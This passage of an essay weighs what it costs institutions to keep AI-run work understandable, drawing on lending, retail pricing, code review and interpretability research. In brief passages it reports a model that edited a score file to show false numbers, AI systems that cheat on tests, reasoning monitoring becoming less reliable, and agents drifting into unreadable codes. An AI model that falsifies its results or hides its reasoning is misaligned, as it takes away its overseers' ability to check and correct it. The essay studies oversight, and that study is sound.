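| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
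| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the other models. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive, because each of the others used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, Steerling scores about 26% below the average. Neither figure isolates the effect of interpretability, since the models also differ in their data and training, and Steerling's smaller amount of computing power could explain much of the gap. A cleaner test would compare Steerling with an opaque model of the same size, trained on the same data.

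The residual is more direct evidence of a trade-off. The team tried removing it to force everything through the concepts, but the model lost so much ability that they kept this uninterpreted part. By the team's own measure, known and unknown concepts together account for about 89% of the finished model's output.

Even without a residual, a person still could not read most of the network. The concept layer comes near the end, after billions of parameters have determined which concepts are present. If Steerling reviewed a loan file, a user might learn that the concept of fraud had influenced its answer but not why the network had detected fraud. The model is easier to inspect than an ordinary one, but it is not interpretable in the sense that a person can read it from input to result. The published tests consist mostly of short questions and problems, and Madsen and colleagues mention systems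 that carry out longer tasks only as a future prospect.

### Explanations as instructions

Li makes the bolder claim that explanations can improve accuracy. His system, RashomonLLM, uses GPT-4o, an ordinary opaque language model, to make predictions from tables. One copy of the model writes rules that describe past cases, such as that a high balance makes new customers more likely to leave. A second copy predicts new cases from those rules, and a third uses the mistakes to rewrite the rules. The system repeats this from different starting instructions, hiding a random fifth of the inputs each time, then keeps the claims that appear in most of the explanations.

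Li reports that this approach beat both specialized and readable models at predicting which bank customers would leave, how long transplant patients would survive, and which live streams people would click on. He also ran a smaller test on simulated credit scores. GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 points with no explanation, 3.36 with a slightly inaccurate one, and 0.81 with the correct one. But the correct explanation described the formula used to generate the scores. Lenders have no such formula for real borrowers, so the test shows how much a good explanation could help, but not that a lender could find one.

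The predictions may also be less legible than they look. Li calls an explanation faithful when it is close to the real pattern in the data, but the lender also needs it to be the actual cause of the decision. GPT-4o is instructed to rely strictly on the written rules, but nobody can read the model to check that it did. The lender could avoid this problem by having a clerk or a simple program apply the rules. It would then have an interpretable model and could measure how much accuracy it lost without GPT-4o.

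### Readable decisions for some applicants

An institution can also combine the two kinds of model, for example by building rules into a neural network's training. A lender could use such a rule to ensure that its model never marks someone down for having fewer missed payments. Garouani and colleagues think such hybrids could replace black boxes in some fields, though they note that most working versions are still demonstrations. The rules make the network more predictable, but a person still cannot follow the rest of its calculations.

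Jabbar Zare and colleagues study another kind of hybrid, in which a short list of rules decides the cases it covers and a black box decides the others. One example, trained on reoffending data, predicts that a person aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend. Two more rules cover other groups, and a random forest makes the predictions for everyone else. The designer can trade readability against accuracy by changing how many cases the rules cover.

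This would let the lender keep readable rules for many applicants and use an opaque model only where it helped. But only some applicants would then get readable reasons for their decisions. On three standard datasets, Jabbar Zare and colleagues found that such models could send some demographic groups to the opaque model much more often than others. They also found that limiting this disparity during training could greatly reduce it with little loss of accuracy. The rules might still settle the easy applications and leave the borderline ones to the opaque model, and borderline applicants are probably the most likely to ask why the lender refused them.

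## What does it cost to keep people able to follow and overrule the work?

The invented lender would have to pay reviewers to check its model's recommendations even if the model were readable and predicted default as well as any opaque one. Applicants would have to wait for the reviews, and some of the reviewers' changes would be mistakes.

Salaries are the easiest part to estimate. If a loan officer spends five minutes on each of 100,000 decisions a year, the reviews take about 8,300 hours, which is full-time work for about five people. At $100,000 each, they cost the lender $0.5 million. If the lender also chooses slightly worse borrowers because it uses the readable model, as in the earlier example, it loses another $1 million. Legibility then costs the lender $1.5 million a year, or 0.15% of the loan book.

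Five minutes is enough to read a page of points and compare it with a payslip, but not to call an employer. At half an hour per decision, the lender would need about 29 officers, at a cost of $2.9 million. The estimate also assumes 100,000 decisions in total. If the lender rejects as many applicants as it accepts and wants a person to review the rejections too, the cost doubles.

The $1.5 million excludes the cost of delay, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how impatient borrowers are and how quickly rivals answer. Five minutes of an officer's work can delay a loan decision by a day, since people apply at night after officers have gone home. If the lender earns $200 a year on each loan and 2,500 borrowers accept a faster offer elsewhere, it loses another $0.5 million a year.

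### When staff can read the algorithm

The lender pays officers partly so that they can overrule the model, which helps only if they are right more often than the model in the cases they change. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found that people at a large fashion company were worse at overruling a model when they could understand it.

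Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of the decisions in the experiment, they received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received them from a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow.

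The allocators accepted the opaque model's advice more often and did better with it. Where the two models were about equally good, overruling the readable one left stores out of stock more often and reduced sales and revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten who made these decisions, two managers, and two of the algorithms' developers. When the readable formula produced a surprising number, allocators often made up a story about how it had reached that number, then overruled it because of that story. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators thought they understood the process better than they did. The allocators had much less to interpret in the machine-learning model. They were also more willing to trust it because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

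The experiment is harder to interpret because the two models differed not only in readability but also in the data they used and in who had worked on them. The allocators might have trusted a readable model just as much if their colleagues had helped to build it. A three-week average also doesn't account for holidays, so an allocator who raised an order before Christmas could have had a good reason. Still, the interviews pose a problem for anyone who defends legibility, because the allocators were doing what a legible institution asks of its staff. They looked at the reasoning, questioned it and corrected what they thought was wrong.

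Evidence from Zara, however, suggests that clearer information can make managers more willing to follow software. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, studied managers who set clearance prices using software that recommended markdowns. The data came from seven sales campaigns, according to IESE Business School. Most managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. They may also have paid more attention to stock and the speed of sales than to revenue, which was their goal. Zara then changed its dashboards to show managers the revenue they had earned in a form that was easier to interpret. According to IESE Insight, this had a strong effect on the managers who had overridden the software most, and they began to follow it more.

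Tapestry's allocators could see how a formula worked, while Zara's managers could see how their own decisions had turned out. People can easily find fault with a formula, but they find it harder to keep overruling one once they see what their past overrides earned. This difference may be enough to explain the conflicting results. Fewer overrides aren't always an improvement, though, because a manager who accepts every recommendation is no longer overseeing the software.

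The lender could give its officers the same kind of feedback by showing each one how many of the loans they approved against the model's advice later defaulted. But this feedback would arrive much more slowly than Zara's, and it would leave out the applicants the officers refused.

Incomplete records can mislead experienced staff. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* reports that after a product ran out, shop staff ordered less of it than the automated system proposed. The paper attributes this to censorship bias. Recorded sales stop when the shelf is empty, so a product that sold out can look less popular than it was. Staff who trusted those figures ordered too little and helped cause the next shortage.

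### What Zalando learned by blocking its managers

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, that tested what would happen if the company ignored its managers' overrides. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

Zalando's software forecasts how well each product would sell at 15 possible discounts, then chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit within limits the company sets. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can then lower a price further. Their changes affected about 7% of daily prices.

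The first experiment covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of the managers' price changes that looked worst in its forecasts. It blocked these changes for a randomly chosen group of products, without telling the managers. As a result, prices in that group were about 30% higher and sales were 65% lower, but profit was 237% higher.

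The last figure is less dramatic than it sounds because some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices, so the percentage starts from a low base. Fifteen days is also too short to show what happened to the clothes Zalando didn't sell. This matters because a manager may mark down a coat in February to avoid having it in the warehouse in June.

The second experiment, with 650,000 products in eight countries, tested all the managers' price changes. Blocking these changes reduced profit on the products managers had tried to reprice by about 13%, which could have been chance. Blocking only the half that Zalando's forecasts rated better reduced profit by 32%. Blocking only the worse half raised profit by about 10%, though this too could have been chance.

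So the managers had information that the software lacked, but they also made avoidable mistakes, such as always setting the same discount in every country when the software could adjust to each market. In interviews, managers said they distrusted the algorithm partly because they could not see how it worked. Opacity therefore seems to have led to overrides at Zalando, even though the readable model was the one that led to more overrides at Tapestry. A firm can't count on an opaque model to stop its staff from interfering.

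Huelden and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to block the overrides that look worst. This could make overrides much cheaper, but the software's forecasts would then determine which corrections people may make. If a forecast is badly wrong, a sensible correction will look like a mistake, and the filter will block it just when the firm needs it. Zalando can find such failures by running more price experiments, but similar experiments are harder to run with loans.

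An alternative is to leave routine cases to a model and unusual ones to people. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, modelled how each salesperson at an aluminium retailer had priced past orders, then showed the salespeople their own model's price while they prepared new quotes. Profit on those quotes rose by 11%. The models had learned only from the salespeople, so the gain came from applying the salespeople's own policies more consistently. The researchers calculated that the salespeople would still do better than the models on complex or unusual orders.

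A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that this happens because people feel a need to contribute even when the system would do better without them.

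The meta-analysis covered AI systems several generations old, so its averages are weak evidence about current ones. But its comparison is still the right one for the lender. If the model predicts default better than the officers do, letting them change its decisions will probably cost money unless they have information it lacks.

The financial effect of overrides depends on how often officers overrule the model and how well they choose. If they approve 2,000 loans a year that the model would have refused, and 10% of those borrowers default instead of the usual 5%, the 100 extra defaults, at $5,000 each, cost the lender $0.5 million, as much as the officers' salaries. If the officers choose well, the same 2,000 approvals could earn money. The $1.5 million therefore includes nothing for overrides. It also doesn't count the errors that reviewers catch.

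### When work arrives faster than people can read it

The lender makes a fixed number of decisions, so its reviews take a fixed amount of time. In software, AI has greatly increased the amount of work that people have to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. Ten months later the average developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

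The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%. Over the same period, the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers did more work even though the percentage of pull requests that people commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that nobody had looked at rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

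The company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had to keep each reviewer's workload where it had been. That is a rough measure of the burden of keeping the work legible, which the company chose not to take on in full. It accepted part of that burden as delay, since pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer between first human review and approval, even after adjusting for their size and author.

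He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat. They point out that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain, so the missing reviews may have been unnecessary, or their absence may have caused problems that had not yet appeared. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable place to look for gains in output.

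Volunteer projects can be even less careful. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source software and found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributions faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from their core members, even though they know less about newcomers.

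Jarred Sumner's AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is a more extreme example of speed. The July 2026 port reportedly involved 535,496 lines of source code in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. Assuming a reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, each day's code would take about 122 hours to read, so about fifteen people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up.

Reading the whole port once would cost about $134,000 at $100 an hour, which many software companies could afford. Finding fifteen people who know the program well enough to notice a mistake would be harder. A single reviewer would need about eight months, and the code would have changed long before then.

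This can happen even when people could understand the code if they read it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI's output could overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

### Does understanding require reading everything?

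Fifteen full-time readers would be necessary only if understanding a program meant reading every line. Managers understand their organizations without reading everything. The head of a hospital does not read every chart, and a newspaper editor can be responsible for an edition without checking every item in it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a less burdensome test for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would select an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defense. Those people could not use AI to help them answer. No single person would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team understood each important part.

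The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how they produced it, and to know the results well. They would not have to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the field understands. If they did not meet this standard, they would have to stop developing that work, and any release that relied on it, until they had fixed the problem.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the audits to add little overhead because they examine only a sample of the work. The audits themselves might well be quick, but preparing for them could take much longer. People who know that an auditor may question them about any of last month's work have to understand all of it, or at least enough to pass. Effective audits would therefore add more overhead than audits that changed nobody's habits, because people would spend more time understanding their work. Companies would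 also lose time whenever a team failed. The audits are still a proposal, so nobody yet knows how large the overhead would be.

Sampling works well for the lender's common errors. If the model mishandles 1% of applications, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 150 hours and cost about $9,000 a year, compared with $0.5 million for reviewing everything. The officers would also have 30 minutes for each file instead of five, and might notice things they would otherwise miss.

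The same sample would probably miss rare errors. If the model badly mistreats ten applicants out of 100,000, the sample has only about a 3% chance of including any of them. Those ten people would also get little comfort from knowing that the lender understood its model well in general. The lender could let any refused applicant request a human review, but someone who received a plausible reason might never request one.

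Tests can cover much more than people can read. Porting a program is a favourable case because the new version should do what the old one did, so developers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. A lender that replaced its model could likewise run the old and new versions and send an officer only the cases where they disagree. But such comparisons miss any mistake that both versions make. Bodkin and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes leave work incomplete or cheat on tests, so someone has to understand the tests even if nobody reads all the code.

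The lender could combine these methods. Officers might spend fifteen minutes on each of the 10,000 applications closest to the line between approval and refusal, and half an hour on each of 300 others chosen at random. That would take about 2,650 hours and cost roughly $160,000, less than a third of the price of reviewing every application. The directors could still follow how the lender works, question it and change its policy, but they would have delegated about 90% of individual decisions to the model, and most loans would be paid out before anyone looked at the decision.

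## Does the cost of understanding AI-run work rise or fall as AI improves?

The lender's cheaper review scheme costs about $160,000 a year when one model makes 100,000 decisions. But the argument about competition concerns the coming years, when AI systems will do more of the work and do it better. By then, staying legible may be too expensive for a firm that can afford it now, or it may cost almost nothing.

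The annual cost of review is a product of four quantities:

cost = pieces of work × share that people examine × hours per piece × hourly wage

Reviewing each of 100,000 loans for five minutes at $60 an hour costs $0.5 million (100,000 × 1 × 1/12 × $60). AI increases the number of items to review and could reduce the time each review takes. At the software company whose pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, reviewers would have had to read each one in about a third of the time to keep the total cost constant.

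### Work that outruns its readers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research division were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the ratio had been below one. A researcher who set aside an hour a day to read what the agents had done would now have to cover about 25 hours of their work in that hour.

More work also brings in more money to pay for reviewing it, but review becomes a larger share of the total cost as AI makes the work cheaper, because the reviewers still earn human wages. Suppose the lender spends $50 on processing a loan and $5 on reviewing it, making review 9% of the total. If AI cuts processing to $5, the same review is half of the total. Even if AI-written summaries halve the time the officer spends on review, it is still a third of the total.

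Whether this matters depends on the product. Borrowers will hardly notice $2.50 on a $10,000 loan. But software may soon consist almost entirely of AI work, so a supplier that spends a third of its budget on reading that work could be much more expensive than one that doesn't. Legibility can therefore cost fewer dollars and still become a bigger disadvantage.

The work may also become harder for people to read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a risk they call legibility collapse. Agents that coordinate may drift from ordinary language towards shorter signals, because these are more efficient or because they happened to work before. For example, the lender's agent and a payroll company's agent might start by exchanging sentences about an applicant's wages and end up exchanging a code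 that nobody wrote down. This could happen without either agent hiding anything, and fewer and fewer people would be able to read the growing logs.

This is a forecast, and few of the firms consulted by Reid and colleagues in mid-2026 were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring agents to attach a readable justification whenever they hand over work, but warn that the justification may not match the agent's actual reasoning.

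### The reasoning that models write down

Developers have had one way to follow AI systems that takes almost no extra work. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, then uses that text as input for the next steps. The text is mostly in ordinary language, so people can read it too. This legibility was a by-product of making models more capable.

Legibility may not stay free. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes intermediate results through the same layers several times without writing anything down. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. If that limit made Astra more expensive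 to run, the extra expense is a cost of legibility that a rival could avoid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy, which gives developers another reason to hide it.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thinks the looped design matters less than this suggests. Reusing layers adds calculation before each piece of text, as ordinary layers do, but doesn't suppress written reasoning. A looped model may need to write fewer steps, but so may a model that is simply larger. This makes Astra look less unusual, though it also suggests that ordinary progress could reduce how much of a model's reasoning people can read.

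OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly calls the monitoring of written reasoning fragile and says it is getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture, in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

### What does it cost to check an explanation?

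AI also makes some kinds of understanding easier. It can summarize a thousand files, translate technical language and answer a director's question about why approvals fell in March. It might even be able to translate agents' shorthand.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can turn what local staff know into records that a head office can store and use. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but headquarters can now learn this from sales data. The lender's directors might likewise learn what only a branch officer used to know. But some of the records Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have in mind are model weights, which a company can copy but people can't read, so headquarters could control knowledge that no one there has.

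An AI-written explanation saves money only if checking it costs less than doing the work again. Suppose a person checks each piece of AI work at cost c, rejects a share q, and redoes the rejected pieces at cost R. The average cost is c + qR, which is less than R only if

c < (1 − q)R

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Experienced software developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so AI could save them time only if checking a suggestion took less than 44% of the time needed to write the code themselves. The limit was even lower because they often made major changes to the AI's code. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, but believed it had made them faster. Coding systems have improved greatly since then. If developers accept 90% of the work, AI can save them time as long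 as checking takes less than 90% of the time needed to write the code.

Better AI therefore makes checking more worthwhile, but whether it reduces the work of checking depends on the kind of claim. Reid and colleagues contrast software, where a program can test the output and mistakes appear quickly, with law, where a qualified person has to assess it. The lender has both kinds of work. A program can instantly confirm that a summary gives the correct total for twelve payslips. But if the summary describes an applicant's income as unreliable, the officer may have to read a year of bank statements to check it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

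Mathematics should be a favourable case, because a proof can be much easier to check than to find. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians then verified the argument and rewrote it so that others could follow it. This was clearly less work than finding a disproof, which no person had managed in 80 years, but it still took nine experts to do it for one result.

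Software could not simply replace them. One research team used an automated system to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's library lacked some of the necessary theory, so the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. Another team finished a translation by assuming the two deepest results without proof. In both cases, somebody had to know enough mathematics to see what the computer had checked.

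Park still wants AI systems to state their most important claims in a form that a machine can check, because fluent prose can persuade people even when it is wrong. He accepts that a valid proof may rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. For example, the lender could use software to prove that every approval followed its written policy, but the proof would not show that the policy was sensible or that applicants' payslips were genuine.

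A second AI system could check the first one's explanations for far less than it costs to employ an officer. But the lender would then need a reason to trust the second system, which might miss the same errors as the first. Automated checks also cost money. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's use of software tools for its customers has a significant computing cost.

### Reading the model instead of its explanation

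Experiments have shown that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its answer. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining the model's internal calculations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the longer paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a method that works on Claude, although nobody designed Claude to be readable in this way. For each word the model knows, the researchers find the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment.

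In one test, researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the list, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This is much better evidence than the model's own account, because changing the supposed reason changed the answer. In another case, a model that was supposed to improve a system's performance score edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the list as the model wrote the false numbers.

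Once researchers have built such a tool, a company could run it on millions of decisions for the price of the computing. This is probably the best reason to expect the cost of legibility to fall. But these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Anthropic calls the tool imperfect. When the researchers removed the patterns, the model could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Sorting loan applicants by risk may be closer to those simpler tasks. If so, the calculation behind a loan decision might never appear in the patterns the tool can read.

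For now, an expert also has to interpret what the tool finds, though better tools reduce the hours the expert needs. Park gives the example of a small neural network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. Researchers worked out its method only because they recognized the mathematics it used.

### Keeping people good enough to judge

Experts learn largely by doing the work that AI is taking over. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that better AI can therefore weaken oversight. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may gradually get worse at noticing what is missing from one. The essay also cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots relied too heavily on automation and made errors around 55% of the time, even when the information they needed was available. Those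 studies show that people who still have their skills may fail to check the automation, and retraining alone may not solve that problem.

The evidence on how AI affects people's skills is mixed. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* cites one study in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped people learn. So AI could also make training cheaper, if institutions use it for that purpose.

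Institutions may have little reason to keep training people who can evaluate AI's work. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities will take fewer students, and eventually too few people will be able to evaluate the AI's research. Workers may also have less reason to build expertise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model implies that local managers have less reason to invest in it once headquarters can own both the knowledge and the equipment that goes with it. Informal teaching may decline too. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where colleagues help with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI counts this as progress because the agents solve the problems, but the staff who ran the sessions presumably also learned from them what was going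 wrong.

The essay's remedy is regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. This would be cheap for the lender at first. Its scheme needs fewer than two full-time officers, and having them spend a tenth of their time judging loans without seeing the model's recommendation would cost about $16,000 a year. The directors could also use those judgments to compare the officers with the model.

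Replacing an officer is harder under the new scheme. When the lender reviewed every application, a beginner could learn on the easy ones. Now most of the files are borderline cases, which beginners are least able to judge. If it takes two years to train someone at $100,000 a year, one replacement costs more than a year of reviews. A rival without officers saves that money immediately, but if it later decides it needs them, it will also have to wait two years.

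### What do people still add?

Staff at the most advanced companies still have to know what their AI systems are doing in order to get good work out of them. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't show how many of these tasks would have failed without help, and some interventions may have been small. But OpenAI says agents need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

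A researcher who has to steer an agent must first find out what it has done. The company would pay for that time even if it cared nothing for legibility, so part of the understanding adds no cost. Similarly, the lender spends $150,000 a year on having officers review borderline applications. If the officers prevent 30 defaults at $5,000 each, the reviews pay for themselves, and the directors can ask the officers about those loans at no extra cost. If a better model leaves only three defaults to prevent, the reviews save $15,000, and legibility costs the lender the remaining $135,000, even though the files are no harder to read.

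Something similar has already happened in chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted matches in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, he recalled drawing such a match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, through their skill in managing the programs.

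Stronger programs later left the managers little to do. Correspondence chess players are allowed to use these programs, and nearly all their games at the highest level now end in draws. Some of these players say they still contribute something, but it barely shows in the results. As Jeannot points out, even the strongest grandmasters can't always explain a program's move, and people trust the move because the program wins.

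The lender can't rely on results in the same way, because a chess game ends within hours and a loan may take years to go bad. Chess also has a fixed goal, whereas someone has to decide whether the lender should accept more defaults to serve young borrowers, and better predictions don't settle that. At OpenAI, too, people still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents produce. People may therefore keep contributing to the choice of goals long after they have stopped improving individual decisions.

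*Understanding-First AI Engineering* argues that people would have reasons to understand AI-run work even if they improved nothing, including working out what they want, governing themselves and satisfying their curiosity. These are good reasons, but they don't lower the lender's costs. Once its officers' reviews no longer improved the borderline decisions, the lender could save $150,000 a year by ending those reviews and keeping only the random sample of 300 files. The directors would then depend on whoever read the sample still being able to tell a good loan from a bad one.

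## Does understanding pay for itself by catching errors?

Even if the lender's reviews no longer improve individual decisions, defenders of legibility can argue for keeping them. They would say that staff who understand a system find serious faults sooner than staff who only watch its results, and that one such fault can cost more than years of reviews.

A fault costs money for as long as it lasts:

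loss = monthly cost × (months to notice + months to locate + months to repair)

Understanding could shorten all three periods. An officer who knows why the model approves people may notice when it approves someone for a bad reason. If she also knows that income figures come from a payroll company, she can check those figures before anyone rebuilds the model. Once the lender has traced the fault to that source, it can send the affected applications to officers and keep lending to everyone else, whereas a lender that knows only that something is wrong must either stop lending or keep losing money.

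Rohde argues that companies that cut experienced staff may keep up their output but lose the ability to recover when something breaks. His conceptual paper offers no new data, so the argument needs evidence from actual failures.

### What can results show on their own?

A lender can notice many faults in its credit model without understanding how the model works. It could set an alarm for when more than 6% of loans default in a year, and the alarm would work equally well for a one-page points scorecard and an opaque model. Such monitoring is cheap, and it works well when faults are common, results arrive quickly and the firm is measuring the right thing.

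Rare faults barely change a lender's overall figures. If the model mishandles ten applicants out of 100,000, the default rate moves by at most 0.01 percentage points. A model with the wrong target may even produce excellent figures. If the lender trains it to predict default within one year, it will look accurate while approving people who default in the second year. A model trained on calm years can also perform well until unemployment rises, and by then the lender has already paid out the money.

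Someone who understood the model could spot each of these faults before the bad results arrived. That doesn't mean someone would.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one dataset, when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, a neural network gave the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

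A less accurate program that learned readable rules had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

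The researchers assumed that the networks had learned that asthma lowered risk. Testing them on more of the same records would not have exposed this error, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could change its coefficient for asthma by hand.

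Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used 14,199 patients from the project to train a readable model, a generalized additive model with charts for a few pairs of factors added. On the same measure it scored 85.7%, slightly better than the opaque methods they tested. It also learned the asthma pattern, and it showed that chest pain and chronic lung disease seemed to protect patients too, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of the work, reports that the researchers believe the old network had also learned the chest pain pattern, which nobody had known because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

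This fault came from the data, not from opacity, and every readable model learned it too. It would have stayed hidden in an opaque model, though, and someone caught it in the readable ones only because they knew enough medicine to find the rule absurd. The case also doesn't show how much understanding is worth. The hospitals never tried the networks on patients, so nobody knows how many people the networks would have harmed, or how many their more accurate predictions would have helped.

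People can also miss errors in a readable model. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It was too large to examine in full, so they showed how it had scored three patients. A dangerous pattern that affected none of the three could have gone unnoticed.

The lender could easily make the hospitals' mistake. Suppose its officers have always phoned borrowers with a history of missed payments a week before each payment is due, and those borrowers have repaid well. A model trained on the records would rate borrowers with missed payments as safer. If the lender then replaces the officers with the model, the calls stop and the model approves the wrong people. Tests on old loans would not reveal the problem, because the officers were still phoning those borrowers.

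### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, an error lasting about 45 minutes cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

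Knight had installed new code on the computers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old program, so when customers' orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old program. That program had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program, which now kept trading after orders were filled and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

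Knight was slow to notice the fault, and then failed to locate or repair it in time. Its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff didn't usually read such messages. Senior employees then saw a huge position building up in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running the old program too. Knight stayed connected to the market throughout. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting ten minutes earlier might have saved roughly $100 million.

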